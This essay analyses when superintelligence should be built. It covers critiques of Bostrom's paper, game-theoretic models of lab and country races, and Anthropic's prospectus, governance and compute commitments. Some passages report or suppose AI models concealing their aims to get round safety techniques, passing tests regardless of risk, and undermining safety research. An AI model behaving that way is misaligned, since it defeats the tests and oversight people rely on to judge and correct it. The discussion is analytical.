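In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence, though few people have influenced his own thinking about AI more than Bostrom. He objects first to the choice of subject. Bostrom says he is only exploring what follows if existing people alone count, but Häggström thinks an author is responsible for choosing what to publish first and what to leave for a future that may never come.

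His next objection is that most people do not want what the paper assumes they want. He suggests that an ordinary person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would more likely find the question absurd. One could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström regards this as paternalism that he cannot support when everybody's life is at stake.

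He also asks who gave permission. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The paper does not mention consent, and he sees this as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He worries in particular that Amodei will read the paper and take it as a reason to go faster.

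Bostrom has answered similar objections from other readers. On future people, he wrote that he would not claim the paper's standpoint is correct, all things considered. He sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views each get a share of the votes. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on the present population than on nuclear waste or the climate.

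One critic replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everybody became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. That seems right, and it is hard to explain from the paper's standpoint. But another commenter cited some evidence on Bostrom's side, a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

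Bostrom replies that grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake. This reply covers concern for relatives who are alive now, but not a wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom said that such a wish belongs in the analysis he had put off.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit used Bostrom's surgery comparison to question who gets to decide. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, whereas the paper seems to leave the choice to a planner who counts years of life. Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and wants to know how people might make small improvements to it.

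This is a convincing defence of doing the research, but it won't reassure anyone who fears that the head of a lab will treat the results as permission. The paper's models make the problem worse, because they give different launch dates for people of different ages and incomes. A launch date that suits a sick 80-year-old also puts at risk a healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait, and calculating an average doesn't establish that the 20-year-old agreed to that risk.

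### How much depends on the risk

People who study AI disagree widely about how large the risk is. In a survey by Grace and colleagues that Jones cites, the median AI researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, depending on the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Bostrom sets out to answer their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

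In the simple rule, the risk at which people should stop waiting depends on k and m, but not on the starting risk. Two people who agree about the pace of safety research should therefore launch at the same level of risk, even if they disagree about the risk today. The starting risk affects only how long they should wait. Each doubling of it adds about 0.7/k years, which is 3.5 years when k is 20% and eight months when k is 100%.

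In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. "High" might mean 20% or 60%. If that were the chance of everybody dying in a launch today, the best wait at a k of 20% would be about three years for the 20% risk and eight years for the 60% risk. If the risk were 10%, the usual survey answer, there would be no reason to wait.

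Those numbers need some care, because Bostrom's risk is the chance that people die, not the chance of a takeover. He cites Christiano's earlier arguments that AI with the wrong goals might leave at least some people alive, so a 60% chance of takeover might mean a 30% chance of death. But survivors might not get 1,400 years of good life either, and some commenters on the paper feared outcomes worse than death. The models don't include such outcomes.

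During the pause, researchers would rely on tests to decide whether to launch, so their ability to measure the risk may matter more than how high it is today.

In Bostrom's model of such tests, researchers start by considering risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk, and a single pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%. With testing, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it fails. In one of his cases, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and cuts the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years but slightly raises the risk.

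All of that assumes that dangerous systems usually fail safety tests. If training for high scores has taught a system to pass regardless of its risk, researchers learn nothing from a pass, and the estimate should stay at 50%. Much of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects at the start of the pause might then be an illusion, which would remove the main reason for hurrying to reach the pause.

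## How a race changes the calculation

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer, because a rival can build the same dangerous system a few months later. If all the labs slowed down together, each could keep its place and everyone would face less risk. Yet each might still gain by breaking such an agreement, and the same is true of countries. The temptation to break it depends largely on how bad it would be to lose the race.

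### Two rivals

In an invented example, two equal labs can each be careful or race. The first to build AGI gets 100, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one races and 25% if both do. A lab that races against a careful rival wins 80% of the time.

Suppose that the loser gets nothing. If both labs are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. A lab that races against a careful rival can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The table shows what a lab can expect from each choice:

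| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 47.5 | 16 |
| Race | 64 | 37.5 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 37.5, when they could have had 47.5 if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Danger alone doesn't easily remove the incentive to race, since the risk from a lone racer would have to rise from 20% to about 41% before keeping an agreement not to race became the better choice.

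Now suppose that living in a world where the rival built AGI is worth 80, perhaps because the loser also gets the new medicines and cheaper goods.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 85.5 | 67.2 |
| Race | 76.8 | 67.5 |

A lab that breaks an agreement now gets 76.8 instead of 85.5, so mutual care is stable if each lab trusts the other. Mutual racing is also stable, though barely. This kind of game is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

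Whether a lab should be careful depends on how likely its rival is to be careful and on the value of losing the race. If losing is worth 80, the lab should be careful when it sees more than about a 3% chance that its rival will be. If losing is worth 60, it needs a 70% chance. Below about 52, being careful isn't the best choice even if the rival is certain to be careful, and above about 81, it is the best choice whatever the rival does.

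The same lab can therefore face different games, depending on whose interests count. Its founders may get little if a rival wins, so their payoffs are close to those in the first table. The payoffs for investors who own shares in both labs, and for employees who mainly want to survive, are closer to those in the second. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the popular argument that "they" will build AGI if "we" don't, and much of the disagreement is about which table is right.

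### How many rivals, and how hostile

Real labs can also be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill varies at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

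Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more hostility both make the winner less careful. The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in skill:

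| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are high partly because, in the model, a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause disaster. The pattern matters more than the exact figures. Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more, because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. The leading labs have overtaken one another within weeks, and leads that short would allow very little care.

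Adding teams to a race can reduce the danger. This happens when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough, because the winner is then likely to be too skilled to need to take risks.

### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. The AI is safe with probability π, and then the first to deploy gets V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D. A rival who is ready to deploy compares two expected results:

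- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the other go first: −(1 − π)D

The loss from disaster is the same whether a company or its rival goes first, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever V is above I/π. But going first has a positive expected result only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where rivals deploy even though each expects to lose by it.

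Suppose I is 10, D is 200 and π is 80%. Rivals deploy once V passes 12.5, although deploying is worthwhile only above 62.5. If V is 40, the expected result is −18 for going first and −40 for letting the other side go first. If the disaster were ten times worse, rivals would still deploy at 12.5, but deploying would be worthwhile only above 512.5. A larger disaster therefore widens the suicide region without delaying deployment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends this to any number of rivals and finds that, if the winner takes everything, the region exists for any expected damage above zero.

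All this assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy just as soon and just as dangerously, so the only choice left is who causes the risk. But in the two-lab example, one lab's care cuts the risk from 25% to 20%, so the danger does not cancel out. Tan defends the assumption for a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. It seems reasonable for the last weeks of a close race, but much less so for a decision made years earlier, when restraint might still change what the rival does.

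Distrust of a rival's safety strengthens the incentive to race. Suppose a lab thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. By going first, it reduces the expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of 10, so the lab would deploy first even if its AI were otherwise worth nothing to it. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, though at most one of them can be running the most careful lab. The premium also grows with D, so a limited disaster that frightened everyone could speed up the race.

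Tan proposes two remedies, a large deposit that a lab would forfeit for deploying unsafe AI and a treaty that shares the prize. In this example, a planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until V reached 112.5. To make the rivals wait that long, the deposit would have to be 400, twice the damage to each side, or the loser would have to receive 44% of the prize. Tan admits that nobody could put up a deposit worth twice the damage from global ruin, though a smaller one would still delay deployment somewhat. Sharing looks more practical, and it helps for the same reason as a better outcome for the loser in the two-lab example.

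### When rivals can respond to each other

Selfish rivals can sometimes hold back without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur, at some yearly hazard rate. A firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of α a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of β.

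In the simplest case, the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because the danger is too small to be worth the lost growth.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, but "pacing" is, which means keeping the best AI level with safety.
- In between, both are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.

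With an α of 30%, a β of 25% and safety research advancing at half of full speed, the thresholds are 2.5% and 15% a year. If safety research advanced at four-fifths of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 6%, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

Danger deters these firms but not the firms in Tan's model, because here the leading firm controls the risk. If it pauses, the risk stops growing until its rival catches up, and by then the rival has its own profits to protect. A firm that falls behind can also recover, because the race has no finish line. If the first AGI gave its owner permanent control of everything, a firm that fell behind could not recover, and Tan's model would be the better guide.

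Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead. With the figures above and a discount rate of 8%, their formula implies that firms facing a 3% hazard rate can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about eight and a half months. At a 5% hazard rate, the limit rises to more than three years. GPT-4 was released about seven months after it was trained, which is close to the shorter limit.

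Openness makes pacing easier, whereas it increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Teams in that model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating and respond. Publishing what labs' internal models can do is therefore most useful while there is still time to react.

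### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually have countries in mind, above all the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their argument before arguing against it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever controls it alone will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. If all this is true, a country that holds back may lose its independence for good.

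Supporters add that AGI's benefits would come sooner. They also doubt that slowing down would improve safety much, because safety research may progress fastest with the most capable models.

Winning might even be the safest course. Rendall and colleagues describe Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a country with a "healthy lead" could spend part of it on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since when everyone knows the leader's position, the leader is more careful the further ahead it is. But this requires a long lead and a winner willing to use it up.

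The two-lab example also gives a reason to race. If its rival is certain to race, a lab does better by racing too in both tables, though by only 0.3 points in the second.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that anyone faces a rival who is certain to race, and take no position on how to treat one. They argue that a country that races makes others more likely to do the same. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about China, which in October 2026 was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it was trying to reach superintelligence first. They trace much of the talk of a race to American technology companies, which gain from it. China could be hiding its intentions, but a country that starts racing on that suspicion may cause China to race too.

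The decisive advantage is also doubtful. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate a nuclear power, and such a lead would be hard to keep. Spies could steal the leading model, since no lab's security can reliably stop a determined state. A country about to lose could sabotage or even bomb its rival's data centres. Winning is therefore worth less, and the race is more dangerous because a country that expects to lose for good has a reason to start a war.

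Supporters might answer that recursive self-improvement could produce a huge lead before anyone had time to react. But people are also most likely to lose control of AI when it is improving that quickly, and a country gains no advantage from an AI it doesn't control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more generally that the assumptions that seem to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that it would be extremely dangerous.

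Racing also leaves less time for safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous behaviour, which helps little if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails. Even perfectly obedient AI wouldn't prevent misuse, a preventive war or a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Those problems need laws and treaties, which AI can't speed up much.

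Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case in a payoff table that they revise as they go. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
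| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, so showing that a race would be terrible for everybody doesn't give either side a reason to stop. The later changes do, but they rest on more speculative claims about how large a lead has to be and how much rivals could gain from cooperating. The table also arguably overstates the value of racing alone, since a lone racer raises the risk of catastrophe too.

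If they are right, a country's best policy is to make its rivals less likely to race. They favour agreements with inspections and penalties, but are unsure about threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Such threats might buy time, but they could also start a war. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away solutions to safety problems, which requires no agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have hurt both countries. However, a rival in a hurry might not take the time to use the solutions it is given.

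A government can order all the labs in its country to slow down at once, which would end a prisoner's dilemma between them even if they didn't trust each other. No one can do the same for countries. But opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that it would make the United States lose ground to its competitors, so the race between countries also makes it harder to end the race between labs.

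### What short timelines do to cooperation

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the expected date directly. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. AGI is worth A to the country that builds it and B to the other. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability x, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

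(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise careful development can be stable.

They then let the countries earn something each year until AGI arrives. Careful development is now stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < N × G.

N is the expected number of years before AGI, and G is how much more a country earns each year by keeping to careful development than by breaking away, perhaps because it spends less on chips or trades more with its rival. Suppose A − B is 100, x is 0.2 and c is 10. The left-hand side is then 20, and the yearly gain has to be larger the sooner the countries expect AGI:

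| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Expected years before AGI | Yearly gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 |

Near AGI can also make cooperation easier. If c is 40 instead of 10, a country that races for AGI loses 10 points on balance, so its only remaining incentive is the extra it gains by accelerating before AGI arrives. If that is 2 points a year, careful development is stable only when AGI is less than five years away. An early date therefore makes cooperation harder for rivals who want the prize more than they fear the danger, and easier for those who fear the danger more. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

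Abraham and colleagues assume that accelerating does not bring AGI sooner, so their model leaves out the time that racing takes away from safety research and diplomacy. Countries would need that time to work out how to monitor each other without exposing their secrets. They would also need it for the threat of retaliation to deter them from breaking agreements. A country that breaks an agreement ten years before AGI faces ten years of retaliation, but one that breaks it in the last few months may face none. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race in its early years but set off a sprint at the end, when the country that is behind can see that it is about to lose.

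Delay can also make an agreement impossible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is too far ahead of safety research never stops, because safety research would take too long to catch up. If the labs were ahead by two years of full-speed progress, and safety research advanced at half that speed, they would have to pause for four years.

Each month of lead is also worth more near AGI. If AI's abilities double every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI about 19% better than its rival's. If recursive self-improvement cuts the doubling time to a month, the same lead makes it eight times as good. A lab that loses three months in the final year before AGI may not have time to recover them, as it would if AGI were 20 years away.

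With an early date, fewer rivals have to agree. Today's most capable AI needs enormous data centres, which only a few companies can afford and which inspectors could find. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three rivals and 35% with ten. If countries take ten years to build an inspection system, it may have to cover many more builders than it would today.

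## What the companies tell investors and what they buy

The head of a lab risks little by giving a loose date for AGI in an interview. A mistake in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, is riskier because American investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has also filed for a share sale, but confidentially. The labs' orders for computing power are better evidence of what they believe, because the labs owe much of the money whether or not their forecasts come true.

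### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. That benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

This duty allows the directors to put the mission before profit, but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, so the rest of humanity can't enforce its interests. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's very high offer for Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought Musk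 was the wrong owner, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. So the duty does much more to protect directors who want to turn down money than to restrain those who don't.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the balance. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold a special share that lets them elect and remove certain directors. According to the prospectus, those directors will make up a majority of the board, but the trust elects only three of the seven by itself, so it can't count on that majority. Shareholders elect another three, and in practice the founders choose them, because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to consent to the appointment.

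Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would run the company only once enough founders had left. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

Public shareholders can't vote Anthropic's founders out for spending too much or too little on safety. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal reasons to seek profit. Financial pressure on the company is more likely to come from its bills. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

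### The danger and the business plan

Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company fear advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without proper safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Anthropic does not state whether it shares these fears. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The wording is milder than that of Amodei, who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

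Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

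Anthropic does not seem to give investors a date for powerful AI. Mowshowitz's ten main findings from the October filing do not include one. The company came closest on 2 November, when it added a sentence reporting that its internal estimates indicate it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting that threshold would bring extra safety rules into force.

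That threshold concerns how fast AI is improving rather than how capable it has become. The statement fits METR's estimate, published three days later, that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. But the statement is weaker evidence than readers might expect from a legal document. A company that warned investors about a risk is harder to sue if it happens, so lawyers prefer to include too many warnings. If the acceleration never comes, nobody is likely to sue Anthropic for saying it might. The warning about existential risk is weaker evidence for the same reasons.

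### The share sale

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares at $83 each. Days earlier it had proposed to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. Anthropic was selling all but 24 million of the 980 million shares itself, for about $79 billion before fees. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) and *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) both put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

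Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is a rate of about $68 billion a year, and buyers of its shares valued the company at roughly 22 times that amount.

Amodei's estimate of the danger would make surprisingly little difference to such a buyer. Suppose the shares are worth nothing if AI destroys humanity. With a 10% chance of that, a price of $1.5 trillion is fair if the company would otherwise be worth

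$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.9 ≈ $1.67 trillion.

With a 25% chance of extinction, Anthropic would have to be worth $2 trillion. An investor who hopes Anthropic will grow several times larger can easily accept that discount, but the chance of extinction is a much bigger problem for everyone else.

### How a forecast becomes an order

A data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, so a lab has to order computing power well before it knows how much it will need. It forecasts what its AI will be able to do by then, estimates how much customers will pay for that, and decides how much of the expected revenue it can safely promise to suppliers.

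A lab can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still misjudge its revenue. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and that AI would do software engineering from end to end within one or two. He also said that new abilities take time to spread through the economy. Anthropic's coding tool is easy to install, but large companies adopt it many months later than individual programmers do because their lawyers and security staff must approve it first.

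Here is an invented example of what a delay can do. A company expects revenue of $600 billion in a certain year and commits to $500 billion of computing for that year. Its revenue has been tripling annually. If growth slips by one year, revenue is only

$600 billion ÷ 3 = $200 billion,

and the company is $300 billion short. Even a two-month slip would reduce revenue to about $500 billion and wipe out the whole margin. The forecast of threefold growth could be exactly right, and the company could still go bankrupt because the growth came a little late.

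Faster growth makes a delay more expensive. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If that continued for two more years, it would reach about $1 trillion, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing to start at the end of 2027. Amodei explained to Patel why he wouldn't. If revenue turned out to be only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune (2026) has the passage). The table starts from revenue of $10 billion a year at the end of 2025:

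| What happens to growth | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion order |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, on time | $1,000 billion | None |
| Tenfold a year, five weeks late | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

So the $800 billion in Amodei's example is only five weeks behind schedule. His forecasts for powerful AI span a year or more, which is far too wide a range to justify such an order.

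A company can also lose by ordering too little, because customers it can't serve may go to a competitor. Economists have a standard rule for this kind of choice. If each missing dollar of computing costs the company u in lost profit, and each unused dollar costs it o, the best order is one that has a

u/(u + o)

chance of being more than the company needs. When the two costs are equal, the company should order enough for its median forecast.

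Anthropic says it takes in more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If the next dollar brought in as much, each dollar of computing Anthropic lacked would cost it more than a dollar of profit, while each dollar of unused computing would waste only a dollar. Under the rule, Anthropic should then order slightly more than its median forecast. But Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Under the rule, this makes sense only if a dollar of unused computing costs Anthropic nine times as much as a dollar of missing computing.

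The likely reason is the risk of bankruptcy, which would cost Anthropic far more than the idle chips because it would also lose everything it might have earned later. A company that expects powerful AI to make it enormously valuable has more to lose by going bankrupt just before that happens, so a strong belief that AGI is near can be a reason to order fewer chips.

Anthropic's caution in ordering computing cost it money in 2026. In the third quarter, it had to rent $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, for significantly more than it pays under its multi-year contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on this rental and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so it could afford to have ordered too little, but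 it could not have afforded an order that was too large by the amounts in the table.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Even an order based on a pessimistic forecast can be huge. When Anthropic's prospectus came out, it left the total of the company's commitments blank. Mowshowitz put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion at the time, and Kahn counted as much as $750 billion. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November, most of it for computing and the infrastructure that supports it.

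EconoTimes gives enough of the payment schedule to work out yearly averages:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, so the lower average after 2030 doesn't mean that it expects to need less computing then. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has ordered so far.

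The first year's bill is slightly larger than Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. From late 2027 to 2030, the yearly bill averages about 1.7 times that revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered, and it says so: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers' outstanding contracts were worth about $10.8 billion, just over 1% of what Anthropic now owes its suppliers. The company has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

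Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in Anthropic's reserve before the share sale. With the $79 billion from the sale, Anthropic could pay the first year's bill almost three times over without any revenue. That makes bankruptcy in 2027 unlikely, but the reserve would cover less than two years of the later bills.

These bills matter for safety because they raise the cost of going slowly. A lab that delays a model for six months loses the revenue from it but usually still must pay for the computing. In the simple model of one owner's choice between profit and survival, restraint cost a fixed share of profit, but with fixed bills this large, losing a fifth of revenue could turn a profit into a loss.

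### OpenAI's plans

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible share sale (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). The company had not made a final decision on timing and was still considering the advantages of staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). As long as the filing stays confidential, outsiders can't compare what OpenAI tells investors about AGI with what Anthropic tells them.

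OpenAI's plans for computing have been even larger than Anthropic's. In October 2025, when it set its goals for automated research, OpenAI put its computing plans at about $1.4 trillion. That was about 70 times its annualised revenue at the end of the year, whereas Anthropic's $901 billion is about 13 times its own. But CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Anthropic has committed to $452 billion over a similar period, so the gap between the companies is smaller than the gap between their headline totals. The $600 billion and $452 billion figures are not quite comparable, since OpenAI's was a target and Anthropic's is a sum of purchase contracts and leases.

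Amodei thinks some of his competitors have been careless. The Decoder took his remarks to Patel to suggest that OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks it is taking. Amodei has an interest in investors believing this, but the arithmetic behind his warning applies to any lab. The larger a company's commitments are relative to its revenue, the more it depends on growing on schedule.

### Money after AGI

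Before its 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI warned investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI then had an unusual structure, in which a non-profit board had control and investors' profits were capped. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in.

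The warning can mean that money might matter less, either because everyone is rich or because everyone is dead, as in the argument about interest rates. It can also mean that a government might tax or take over the company that builds AGI. In each case, investors should want to be paid before AGI arrives, whereas investors in an ordinary technology wait for the product to work.

OpenAI removed the caps when it converted, and its investors now hold ordinary shares. The question still applies to them, and to Anthropic's shareholders as well. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shareholders should expect no dividends. They can profit only by selling their shares later, and if Amodei's date of 2027 or 2028 is right, most of them will sell after powerful AI arrives.

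OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, went further and made some payments depend on AGI. The two companies changed the terms twice:

| Terms | Who decides whether AGI has arrived | What happens if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to the AGI technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel of experts has to agree | Revenue sharing ends, but Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 |
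| From April 2026 | No longer matters for revenue sharing | Revenue sharing continues |

Under the original terms, OpenAI could gain a great deal by declaring AGI early, and its own board made the decision. The $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 addressed this problem. Profit is easy to check but has little to do with intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. A lab could also build a system that outperformed every human expert and lose money on it for years, so the test might not be met until long after the system was in wide use. An expert panel could have judged what the AI can do, but it would first have had to choose a definition of AGI.

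These negotiations probably happened partly because both companies thought AGI was near, since neither would have cared much about a clause that could not take effect for 30 years. But a vague clause can cause problems even if AGI never comes. New investors want to know how much of OpenAI's revenue goes to Microsoft and for how long, so a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to settle such questions first.

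### A bet on AGI or on demand

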